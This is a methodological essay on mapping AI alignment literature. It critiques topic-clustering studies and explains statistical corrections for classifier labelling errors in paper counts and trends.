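After deciding which papers count as alignment research, map-makers have to divide them into subfields. They can define the subfields first and have a classifier assign papers to them, as Silva and Oduro did, or they can let software group similar papers and name the groups afterwards. The second approach appeals to people mapping alignment because researchers there have no agreed list of subfields. But it makes mistakes harder to find, because the groups aren't defined in advance and so there are no reference labels to show that a paper is in the wrong one.

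### From abstract to named cluster

The usual method has four steps, which a popular software package called BERTopic runs in sequence. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025), for example, used BERTopic to divide descriptions of funded research projects into 13 topics.

A language model first turns each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers. BERTopic's default model produces 384 numbers per text and one of OpenAI's produces 1,536, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026). The model's training affects which texts end up close together. SPECTER, a model for scientific papers, learned partly from citations, so it tends to place a paper near the work it would cite.

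The software then reduces the hundreds of numbers to a few, usually with a program called UMAP. UMAP finds each paper's nearest neighbours and arranges the papers in a space with fewer dimensions so that neighbours stay close together. The analyst chooses how many neighbours UMAP considers. A higher number preserves more of the overall shape but less of the fine local detail.

In k-means clustering, the analyst picks the number of clusters, k. The program places k centres among the papers, assigns each paper to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. HDBSCAN, BERTopic's default, groups papers in dense regions without a preset number of clusters and leaves papers in sparse regions unclustered. Ward's method starts with each paper as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least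 increases the spread within clusters.

Finally, a person or an LLM names each cluster from BERTopic's list of words that are common in that cluster and rare elsewhere. BERTopic takes these words from the original text but forms the clusters from embeddings, so the words may not reflect why the papers were grouped together.

In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) embedded papers about LLMs from 77 computer science conferences, grouped them into 50 clusters with Ward's method and had Google's Gemini name each cluster. They don't report checking the clusters or the names. They describe one cluster, "LLM for Embedding", as the top priority of British research. That finding is hard to interpret because the name could cover papers that build embeddings, papers that use them, or a mixture of loosely related work on representing text.

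### Grouping by words or by citations

Older topic models work directly with words. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities and each paper as a mixture of topics. The software works backwards from the word counts to the topics most likely to have produced them. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a table X with a row for each paper and a column for each word. A cell has a high value when the paper often uses a word that is rare elsewhere. NMF then looks for two smaller tables, without negative numbers, whose product is close to the original:

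X ≈ W × H

W gives the amount of each topic in each paper, and H gives the weight of each word in each topic. Both models allow a paper to be mostly about interpretability and partly about deception, whereas k-means puts it in one cluster. An analyst can also see which words define a topic. However, the models rely only on which words occur together, not on what they mean. They may separate a paper on "steerability" from one on "alignment" that studies the same thing, and they draw together papers that use "alignment" in different senses.

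Citation clustering, the method behind OpenAlex's topics, avoids these vocabulary problems. But the alignment literature includes many new papers, which have few citations, and many forum posts, which are mostly missing from citation databases.

### The 2022 map of alignment research

The best-documented attempt to cluster alignment research is by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, which also circulated as *Researching Alignment Research*. They collected posts, papers, books, interview transcripts and wiki entries, and analysed the two largest non-overlapping sources, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. They used SPECTER to convert each title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

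Kirchner and colleagues then applied k-means with five clusters. They chose five with the elbow method, plotting the spread within clusters against k and looking for the point where adding another cluster stops reducing it much. They acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective. To name the clusters, they looked at the most prolific writers in each and skimmed the articles, then checked the names against the most common words.

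| Cluster | Articles | Written by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | up to 29% |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | up to 45% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | up to 13% |
| AI governance | 383 | up to 18% |
| Value alignment | 670 | up to 25% |

The last column adds up the published counts for each author, so it counts joint articles more than once. The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, although the two sources contain 2,845 articles by the study's count.

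The cluster names are less reliable than the clusters. In the appendix, the word clouds for the first three clusters have different titles: "reinforcement learning", "agent foundations" and "language modeling". The cluster called "agent alignment" thus becomes "reinforcement learning", a subject many researchers work on without trying to align anything. Its most prolific author is Sergey Levine, who is best known for work on robot learning. A reader who saw only the name "agent alignment" could take all 567 articles to be about aligning AI agents, though many might be general reinforcement learning research.

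The clusters may also partly reflect who wrote the articles and where they were published. Kirchner and colleagues took it as a good sign that different people dominated different clusters, because SPECTER's input included the articles' prose but not their authors' names. However, prose style can also vary by author and venue. Up to 45% of the foundations cluster comes from five people, most of it on the Alignment Forum, while work on agent and tool alignment mostly appeared on arXiv. A forum post's opening paragraphs read very differently from an academic abstract, so an embedding could separate the two even when they share a subject. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team's summary for a forum audience, lists this among the remaining biases. Clustering the arXiv papers alone would show whether the same divisions appear without the difference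 in format.

### A decline that never happened

The study's first chart of publications showed a sharp fall in alignment papers on arXiv after 2019, while Alignment Forum posts kept increasing. The team suspected that the fall came from how it had collected the papers. It had started from the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database as it stood in early 2020 and added papers from other lists, many of which nobody had updated since. It had also added papers conservatively to avoid including irrelevant ones.

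Kirchner and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings to find the missing papers. The positive examples were the 707 arXiv alignment papers. The negative examples were 1,679 arXiv papers that those papers cited but that were not in the collection. They trained on 80% of these examples and tested on the rest.

The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks papers, but it doesn't measure how many papers above a particular cutoff are correct. The classifier also rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, which was an easy test. It gave high scores to most Alignment Forum posts, a harder test because its training data included no posts.

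The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category and added those that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the fall disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

The original decline was almost certainly false, because the outdated lists alone explain it. The new curve is less certain. The classifier added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original 707. The study gives no precision for the 75% cutoff, which the team chose by looking at the scores of forum posts and skimming papers. With an AUC of 0.75, many of the additions could be wrong. But the test may have been unfairly hard. The original collection was conservative, so some of the cited papers used as negative examples were probably alignment papers, and the test would have counted it as an error when the classifier recognised them. Reading 100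 of the added papers would have given a rough estimate of precision.

After adding the papers, Kirchner and colleagues ran UMAP again on the enlarged collection and found the five original clusters still in separate regions. This is a weak test of whether the clusters survived, because adding papers does not change the embeddings of the old ones. The old clusters were as far apart in the 768 dimensions as before, so UMAP would probably separate them again. Running k-means on the whole collection would be a better test, because the added papers outnumbered the original articles and could have moved the cluster centres. When a reader of *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* raised this, a member of the team agreed that the clusters might look slightly different.

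### White space on a two-dimensional map

The same forum summary describes alignment foundations as largely disconnected from the more applied work on agents and tools, citing the distance between them on the UMAP plot. It also reports that the added arXiv papers seemed to fill some of the gaps between foundations and agent alignment. So part of the empty space on the original map came from the outdated lists. The plot is therefore poor evidence of a divide between theoretical and applied alignment research, though there may be one, as others had suggested.

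Two-dimensional plots would distort distances even if the collection of papers were complete. In three dimensions, four equally different subfields can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every pair is the same distance apart. No arrangement of four points on a flat page does this. If they sit at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs are 41% further apart than the neighbouring ones, and a reader would wrongly conclude that some subfields are more closely related than others. Five equally different subfields need four dimensions.

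UMAP also introduces distortions. It gives much more weight to keeping each paper's neighbours close than to preserving the distances between groups, so the width of a gap has no fixed meaning. The area of a cluster has no fixed meaning either, because a setting controls how tightly UMAP packs the points. Kirchner and colleagues used 250 neighbours and found that the picture became unstable below about 40.

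UMAP's distortions can affect the clusters only when the clustering happens after the reduction. The team ran k-means on all 768 dimensions and used UMAP only to draw the plot, so the distortions did not affect its clusters. This answers a concern from a reader of the forum summary, who worried that the team had clustered in two dimensions and lost information. BERTopic clusters after the reduction, so UMAP's distortions can change which papers it groups together.

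### How much the clusters change between runs

UMAP and k-means both start from random positions, so running the same program twice on the same papers can give different clusters. The standard way to compare two results is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how far the two runs agree on which pairs of papers belong together.

Take six papers, A to F. One run produces the clusters ABC and DEF. Another produces AB and CDEF. There are 15 possible pairs. The first run puts 6 pairs together (3 in each cluster), and the second puts 7 together (1 and 6). Four pairs are together in both: AB, DE, DF and EF. If the cluster sizes stayed the same but the papers were shuffled at random, the expected number would be 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The highest possible number is taken to be the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5. Then

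ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here, moving one paper, C, to another cluster lowered the index to 0.32 because C was one of only six papers in the collection.

In a large collection, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between two runs gives a rough estimate of the share of papers that change cluster. If there are many clusters of similar size and papers move at random, the ARI is about (1 − m)², where m is the share that move, because a pair stays together only if neither paper moves. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic-model software often reaches an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs, which corresponds to about 15% of documents changing cluster. The 0.72 may be low, since the paper introduces a competing method.

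*Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how the QAnon conspiracy theory harms personal relationships, ran three kinds of topic model three times each on 12,747 posts, with 50 topics in every run. The last column of the table uses the same conversion.

| Method | ARI across runs | Rough share of posts changing topic |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.87 | 7% |
| LLM-based topic model | 0.53 | 27% |
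| LDA | 0.14 | 63% |

The LLM-based model, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, was also poor at telling topics apart, and the word lists describing its topics mostly repeated one another. Abstracts are more uniform than online posts and contain more technical terms, so all three methods may do better on papers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an LLM will sort papers more consistently than older software.

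LDA's instability also depends on the number of topics. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) trained LDA models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random starting point, and compared how they arranged the same documents. The seed mattered more with five topics than with 200. According to the paper, two models can produce topic lists that look different and still arrange the documents in the same way, so comparing topic names is not enough.

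Word-based models can be stable. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) found that NMF gave consistent topics across random starts, even with more than 25 topics. The study settled on 20 topics, but a 40-topic version also had separate topics for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells. Anyone looking at the 20-topic version might think that COVID researchers had neglected stroke. Both versions were consistent between runs, so a stability test would not have revealed the missing topics. A small subfield of alignment, such as work on scheming, could be missing from a map in the same way.

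Software settings also have a large effect. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, ran BERTopic 1,140 times with different settings on two datasets. In the larger dataset, the number of sentences that BERTopic left without a topic ranged from about 41,800 to 62,200. Compton concludes that settings that reduce this number mostly make the biggest topics bigger. But in the paper's results, the measure of imbalance between topics moved in opposite directions in the two datasets, so this conclusion needs more evidence.

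The choice of algorithm can matter more than the settings. In the same study, the 20 largest BERTopic topics covered 9.2% of sentences, and those from a similar program, Top2Vec, covered 15.2%. A 20-topic LDA model covered every sentence, because LDA always assigns a topic. The share of a literature that is "about" a subject can therefore be many times larger with one program than with another. The effect of the embedding model is harder to judge, because the comparisons Compton cites also used different texts.

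Analysts often fix the random seed, which lets others reproduce and check a result but doesn't make it stable across seeds. If seeds 42 and 43 give different maps, publishing only the map from seed 42 hides the disagreement. Kirchner and colleagues tried several runs and describe their k-means clusters as robust, but give no measure of that robustness.

### CSET's citation clusters

In its 2022 study of three areas of AI safety, CSET used existing clusters from its Map of Science. Analysts listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped any in which less than 40% of the papers were relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers. Three clusters were on robustness,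 two on interpretability and three on reward learning, which means having an AI system learn its goal from people.

The sampling is the most useful check on any of these maps because it estimates, to within ten percentage points, how many papers in each cluster belong there. In the largest cluster, on inputs designed to fool a model, 96% of papers were relevant, compared with 68% in one on robots learning from people. Weighting the estimates by cluster size gives about 12,700 relevant papers, or 84% of the total. However, for one reward-learning cluster, the main text gives 81% and the appendix gives 56%, a difference too large for the margin of error to explain. Using the appendix's figures lowers the relevant share of the reward-learning papers from 72% to 63%.

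The method also leaves papers out. The five discarded clusters were all candidates for interpretability, and CSET estimated that they contained about 530 relevant papers, compared with about 4,200 in the two it kept. One of the five included work on how neural networks represent language, which would count as safety research in more recent maps of the field. Other relevant papers were probably scattered across clusters outside the list of 42.

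Citation clusters can also group very different kinds of work. In one cluster the analysts found, about 41% of the papers dealt with AI safety or AI risk. Its most cited works include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 technical research agenda, and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book predicting that machines will overtake human intelligence within decades. Someone writing about the future of AI might well cite both.

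By the time the study came out, CSET had updated its map and the eight clusters no longer existed. The analysts listed the closest match for each in the new version, but anyone extending their growth charts would be following different sets of papers from the ones the analysts had checked.

### Clusters as a first draft

Some recent studies use clusters only to prepare for human reading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,770 AI ethics papers. They ran BERTopic and drew networks of terms that occur together, but found both too coarse to compare individual risks. The plots helped them draft a taxonomy, which they refined over three rounds. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned up to three categories from each relevant list. Papers and categories appeared in random order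 to reduce bias.

This avoids the problem of unstable clusters, since the final labels don't depend on them. The labels depend instead on one reader's judgment, and the study reports no measure of agreement with a second reader. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, while most of the safety papers come from the publication lists of selected laboratories and researchers. Differences in subject between the two collections may therefore come partly from comparing conference papers with laboratory output.

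Embeddings can reflect more than a paper's subject matter. The study used them to measure the average similarity between safety and ethics papers, which rose over the years. This could mean that the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that it could also mean that more researchers are writing with AI tools, which make their prose more alike.

### Topics beside human labels

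*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* used topic models twice, first to remove clearly irrelevant clusters with BERTopic before annotators read the remaining 790 papers. BERTopic assigned no topic to 285 of about 1,089 papers (26%). The survey kept these papers for human reading, but a map that counted papers by cluster would have omitted them.

The filter also used unusual settings. UMAP considered only two neighbours per paper, far below the 40 at which Kirchner and colleagues' picture became unstable, and BERTopic then clustered the papers in the resulting two dimensions. The two collections differ, so the threshold may not carry over exactly, but a different random seed could well have produced different clusters and removed different papers. The sizes of the removed clusters add up to 298 papers, though the text gives 373. One of these clusters, with 69 papers, was on alignment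 and evaluation of models that handle images as well as text. Some of its papers may have been about aligning models with people's values, but nobody read them to check.

The survey applied NMF with ten topics to its final 281 papers and compared the result with human labels for what each paper was trying to align a system towards, such as safety or fairness. The annotators had trained on 100 papers, discussing their disagreements after each batch of 50, and their average kappa for whether a paper was about alignment rose from 0.55 to 0.80. The table compares the closest matches.

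| Subject | Papers with the human label | Papers in the nearest NMF topic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 62 | 32 |
| Culture | 33 | 16 |
| Personalisation | 31 | 25 |
| Morals and ethics | 26 | 22 |
| Factuality | 22 | 17 |
| Bias and fairness | 19 | 45 |
| Values | 15 | 28 |

Annotators could give a paper several labels, whereas the survey put each paper only in its highest-weighted topic. This would make the human counts larger and may explain much of the difference for safety and culture. It cannot explain the difference for bias and values, where the topic is larger than the label. One likely reason is that the annotators marked 69 papers as having no clear target, while NMF assigned every paper to a topic. The topic nearest to bias also covered truthfulness and stereotypes.

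Another 75 papers fell into two topics about learning from human preferences, which is a method rather than a goal. NMF could put a paper that uses preference data to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests in one of these topics, while a person could classify it under safety. Reading the NMF topics as a list of goals would make safety research seem about half as common as the annotators found.

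### When different groupings can both be right

The survey treats its two groupings as complementary, and defenders of clustering can argue that different maps of a literature generally complement each other. A paper on jailbreaks belongs with other work on adversarial attacks if the map sorts by technique, with misuse if it sorts by risk, and with language models if it sorts by the system under study, and each grouping is useful to somebody. Groupings by citation and by subject can also differ, because people who study the same problem don't always read each other's work. Kirchner and colleagues note of their own clusters that articles can be similar in meaning without sharing a method or research agenda.

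This is a good defence when the maps answer different questions. It does not cover two runs of the same program that produce different groupings because of a random seed, since changing the seed does not change the question. It also limits what a map-maker can conclude. If several groupings are equally valid, a small cluster in one of them is weak evidence that researchers neglect a subject, because another valid grouping might give the same subject twice as many papers.

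A practical compromise is to run the clustering 20 or more times, with different seeds and a few different numbers of clusters, and record how often each pair of papers ends up together. Groups that stay together in nearly every run are reasonable candidates for subfields. Papers that keep changing groups are better labeled borderline than forced into one group.

Stable clusters can still have misleading names. To test the names, a map-maker could ask two people to sort 100 random papers under them, without showing them the software's assignments. If the two people agree with each other but not with the software, the names describe something other than what the software found. CSET's sampling comes closest to this test, but its analysts checked whether papers in a known cluster were relevant, rather than working out which cluster each paper came from.

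## What labelling errors do to counts and trends, and how to correct them

Most readers of a landscape map look at its totals, growth rates and comparisons between countries, and rarely at individual papers. Some labelling errors cancel out in these figures and others get larger. An analyst who knows how often the classifier errs, and on which kinds of papers, can work out which errors will cancel out and can often correct the figures.

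### Errors that cancel in a total

The true number of papers depends on the number flagged and the classifier's two main error measures:

true papers = flagged papers × precision / recall

ETO flagged about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, and its classifier had 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall when tested. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 32,900 of the flagged articles are about AI safety and the true total is about 41,000. The published count would then be only 9% too high.

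However, that count would include about 12,100 articles that don't belong, more than a quarter of those flagged. It would also miss about 8,300 that do belong, a fifth of all safety articles. These errors partly offset each other in the total, but they can distort figures that depend on which articles ETO flagged. For example, ETO reports an average of 28 citations for a safety article and 16 for an AI article. If the wrongly flagged articles are ordinary AI articles with an average of 16 citations, the correctly flagged ones average about 32.

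### Why precision falls when a category is rare

The calculation above assumes that the test results also describe the full collection. For precision this is usually a bad assumption, because precision depends on how common the category is:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated papers that the classifier flags, or 1 minus specificity. In ETO's test, about 31% of the articles were about safety and the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. The table shows how precision changes when recall stays at 79.8% and safety articles become rarer.

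| True share of safety articles | Precision if 13% of other articles are flagged | Precision if 1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 73% | 97% |
| 10% | 40% | 90% |
| 2% | 11% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 29% |

ETO flagged only about 2% of AI articles, so its classifier's false-positive rate in use must be far below 13%, and the 73.1% precision from the test does not carry over to the 45,000 flagged articles. The estimated total depends heavily on the actual false-positive rate. Assuming recall is still 79.8%, the true total is about 56,000 if the classifier never flags an unrelated article, about 43,000 if the false-positive rate is 0.5%, and about 29,000 if it is 1%. To find out which estimate is closest, ETO would have to hand-label a new random sample of AI articles, including ones the classifier rejected.

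### What errors do to growth rates

Classification errors often matter less for growth rates than for totals, because a classifier that misses a fifth of the papers every year still shows the right growth rate. Growth in the flagged count equals true growth only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same at both ends of the period. A constant false-positive rate doesn't guarantee this. As a field grows, correct flags make up a larger share of all flags and precision rises, so early counts are inflated more than later ones and growth looks too slow.

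The LessWrong tracker *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports a 25-fold rise in safety's share of papers from 2019 to 2026, starting from only 9 of 2,701 papers. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of unrelated papers in both years, about 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 would be mistakes, compared with about 22 of the 999 from 2026. Removing these mistakes would change the rise in share from 25-fold to 55-fold.

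A change in recall can have the opposite effect. Suppose the true number of papers grows from 100 to 1,000 while recall rises from 50% to 80%, because authors settle on standard terms that the classifier recognises. The classifier finds 50 papers in the first year and 800 in the last, so tenfold growth looks sixteenfold. This could easily happen when the definition of safety refers to highly capable systems. An LLM might exclude a 2020 paper on teaching a small simulated robot human preferences but include a 2025 paper that applies the same idea to a chatbot.

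Recall can also fall when papers use vocabulary newer than the classifier. ETO introduced its first set of emerging-technology subjects for the Research Almanac in May 2023, and its documentation describes no later retraining of the safety classifier. If the classifier dates from then, it learned from articles written before most work on jailbreaks and scheming. Its keyword and pattern rules may miss a larger share of papers from 2024 than from 2019, which would make recent growth look slower than it was. ETO also warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, which would also lower recent counts.

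The next table compares the growth reported by three maps. The multiples for the two conference maps come from their yearly counts.

| Map | Period | Growth in papers | Growth in share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | 4.1-fold | not reported |
| LessWrong tracker | 2020–2023 | 3.9-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2023 | 4.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| LessWrong tracker | 2023–2025 | 7.4-fold | 4.0-fold |
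| Silva and Oduro | 2023–2025 | 8.0-fold | 4.3-fold |

The two conference maps agree well from 2023 onwards and less well before that, when the counts are very small. In 2020, one map has 26 safety papers and the other has 34. Silva and Oduro report that safety's share of accepted papers rose about 13-fold from 2020 to 2025. If 17 of their 34 papers from 2020 were wrongly labelled as safety, which is only 0.24% of that year's papers, the rise would be about 26-fold. Their confidence intervals cover sampling error but not classification error, which is probably larger because they classified every accepted paper rather than a sample.

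Even so, labelling errors almost certainly did not create the upward trend. If safety's true share had stayed flat, recall would have had to be 13 times higher in 2025 than in 2020. Recall can't exceed 100%, so it would have been below 8% in 2020, which is implausible for an LLM using one prompt for all years. If recall rose from 50% to 80%, the true share would still have risen about eightfold. Silva and Oduro also checked that the trend has the same shape before and after the second pass that removed doubtful papers.

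Other evidence supports the direction of the rise but not its size. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used LLM-based clustering on more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences and found that topics on safety and robustness grew fastest. It did not start from a definition of safety, so it is a somewhat independent check, although it must cover many of the same papers.

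ETO's latest country figures show much slower growth in safety research than the LessWrong tracker does. The *AI safety* page of ETO's Research Almanac reports that American safety articles increased by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while ETO's page for AI as a whole reports a 35% increase in American AI articles. Safety's share of American AI research therefore rose by about 23%. On the LessWrong tracker, safety's share of conference papers rose about 12-fold over the same years. ETO's broader definition probably explains most of the difference, because work on robustness, explainability and bias was already common in 2019.

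Changing the classifier partway through a series can create a false trend. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of LLMs as annotators for social science, found that different models err in different directions. It warns that a researcher who switches models mid-project may reverse a finding without changing the analysis. Map-makers who add papers each year will often want to switch to a better model, and they can avoid an artificial jump by relabelling the old papers with it.

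### Comparing countries, venues and institutions

If a classifier has the same error rates for two groups of papers, it shrinks the difference between them:

difference in flagged shares = (recall − false-positive rate) × difference in true shares

If a classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both groups, a true gap of 5 percentage points is measured as about 4, and the group with more safety research still has the higher measured share. If the error rates differ between groups, the measured gap can be too large, too small or reversed. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which examines the effects of LLMs disagreeing on labels, states that the errors must average zero in every group compared for the comparison to be unbiased.

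ETO's country figures for 2019 to 2024 show how much this can matter. The last column corrects for an assumed 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate in every country.

| Country | AI articles | Flagged as safety | Flagged share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 2.8% |
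| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The correction barely changes the American figure but removes more than half of China's and three quarters of India's. Safety's share of AI research is three times as high in the United States as in China before the correction and seven times as high after it. Unequal recall could instead narrow the gap. If the classifier made no false positives but found 80% of American safety articles and only 50% of Chinese ones, the true American share would be about twice the Chinese share. The United States leads in all these calculations, so its ranking looks fairly reliable, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

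The figures also exclude articles without an English title or abstract. ETO explains that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, which excludes a significant amount of global research. The restriction lowers the Chinese count, but its effect on the Chinese share is unclear because it removes articles from both the safety total and the AI total. The share would be wrong only if Chinese-language AI articles are about safety more or less often than English-language ones.

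Missing abstracts could also create apparent differences between groups. In ETO's underlying database, which covers all subjects, 68% of articles have an English title but only 41% have an English abstract. For many articles, the classifier therefore has only a title, which often doesn't show that a paper is about safety. Countries whose journals supply fewer English abstracts would then seem to do less safety research than they actually do.

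Changes in how ETO identifies authors' countries have affected its figures even more. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported American authors on 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The next release gave 30% for 2018 to 2023, and the newest gives 21% for 2019 to 2024. The counts show that most of this decline is not real. Thirty percent of the 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 is about 13,500 American articles, compared with 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The two periods share five years, so the count could fall this much only if American authors published about 1,700 more safety articles in 2018 than in 2024. But ETO's figures show American output growing strongly since 2019.

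ETO updated its data sources and the software that links authors to organisations in October 2025, between the last two releases. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the new affiliation data as more accurate. If so, the newest figure is the most accurate, and the older ones overstated the American share. A time series of the three releases would show changes in ETO's software.

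A few labelling errors can also reverse a close comparison between fields. Silva and Oduro report that safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers against 1,213. Moving 35 papers from safety to ethics would reverse the order. At the machine learning and language processing conferences alone, safety leads by 1,255 to 836. Reversing that lead would mean moving 210 papers, so labelling errors are much less likely to overturn it.

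A label may also depend on which institution a paper comes from. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that cues about prestige shifted LLM annotations of business texts by 12 to 13 points. It recommends removing identities unless they are part of what the researcher is measuring. The recent conference maps avoid this problem because they gave their models only titles and abstracts. ETO's labelling rules, however, could use an article's venue and publication year as well as its text. If any rule makes a safety label more likely for later articles or for particular conferences, it will account for some of the differences between years and venues.

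### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows a classifier's recall and specificity can correct a flagged share directly. The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A classifier flags the papers it correctly recognises plus some unrelated ones:

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

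Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 3% of papers and has 80% recall and 99% specificity. The true share is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.79, or about 2.5%.

The formula's main advantage over the simpler correction with precision and recall is that it needs no assumption about prevalence in the test sample. But when the category is rare, it needs a very accurate estimate of specificity. Suppose the analyst estimates specificity by reading 500 unrelated papers, of which the classifier flagged 5. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.2%.

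The correction can also give impossible answers if the error rates come from the wrong kind of sample. Putting ETO's flagged share of 2% and the test's 13% false-positive rate into the formula gives a true share of about minus 17%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the classifier must also do better than random guessing. As its recall approaches its false-positive rate, the formula's denominator approaches zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

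### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that doesn't require recall or specificity. The analyst hand-labels a random sample of the papers and runs the classifier on everything. The sample shows how far the flagged share is from the true share, and the analyst subtracts this difference from the flagged share among the remaining papers:

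corrected share = flagged share among unread papers − (flagged share in the sample − true share in the sample)

For example, an analyst has 50,000 papers and reads 1,000 at random. The classifier flags 3% of the unread papers. It flags 30 papers in the sample, but the analyst finds that 25 of the 1,000 are about safety. Subtracting the classifier's overcount in the sample gives a corrected share of 3.0% − (3.0% − 2.5%) = 2.5%.

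Hand labels alone would also have given 2.5%. Using the classifier narrows the confidence interval when its errors vary less from sample to sample than the labels do, because the analyst only has to estimate the average error. A poor classifier can widen the interval. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the classifier's contribution by a number, λ, which can be set to zero to ignore the classifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as hand labels alone.

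Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Their formulas give the following margins for the example above, with 80% recall and 99% specificity.

| Method, using 1,000 random hand labels | 95% margin around a 2.5% share |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±1.0 point |
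| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±0.7 points |

With the best λ, the classifier narrows the margin of error about as much as another 1,000 hand labels would, but an estimate of 2.5% ± 0.7 percentage points still leaves the size of the field uncertain by more than a quarter. Reducing the margin to 0.25 percentage points would take hand labels for more than 8,000 randomly chosen papers.

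### Design-based supervised learning

Random samples are inefficient for rare categories because most of the labels go to papers that are obviously unrelated. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning, which lets the analyst read some kinds of paper more often than others. The only requirement is that the analyst knows each paper's chance of selection and that no paper's chance is zero. The method gives every paper a corrected label:

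corrected label = predicted label + (1 / chance of selection) × (hand label − predicted label)

The second term applies only to papers that someone read. In the full method, a statistical model makes the predictions from the classifier's label and other information about each paper, and it never makes a prediction for a paper it was trained on. In a simple example, the prediction can be 1 for a paper the classifier flagged and 0 for one it rejected.

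Suppose the classifier flags 1,500 of 50,000 papers. The analyst reads a random sample of 500 flagged papers and 500 of the 48,500 rejected ones. Each flagged paper has a 1 in 3 chance of selection, and each rejected paper has a 1 in 97 chance. The analyst finds that 333 of the flagged papers in the sample and 3 of the rejected ones are about safety.

- An unread paper keeps its prediction, so the 1,000 unread flagged papers add 1,000 to the total.
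- A flagged paper that the analyst confirms gets 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1, and 333 of them add 333.
- A wrongly flagged paper gets 1 + 3 × (0 − 1) = −2, and 167 of them subtract 334.
- A wrongly rejected paper gets 0 + 97 × (1 − 0) = 97, and three of them add 291.

The corrected total is 1,290 papers, or about 2.6%. A label of −2 or 97 makes no sense for a single paper, but the labels have the right average. They can therefore replace the classifier's labels in comparisons of years, countries or venues, even if the classifier makes more mistakes in some groups than in others.

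The uncertainty in this example comes from the missed papers, since finding two or four instead of three would change the total by 97. If the classifier gives scores, an analyst could reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the rejected papers that scored close to the cutoff and fewer of the rest.

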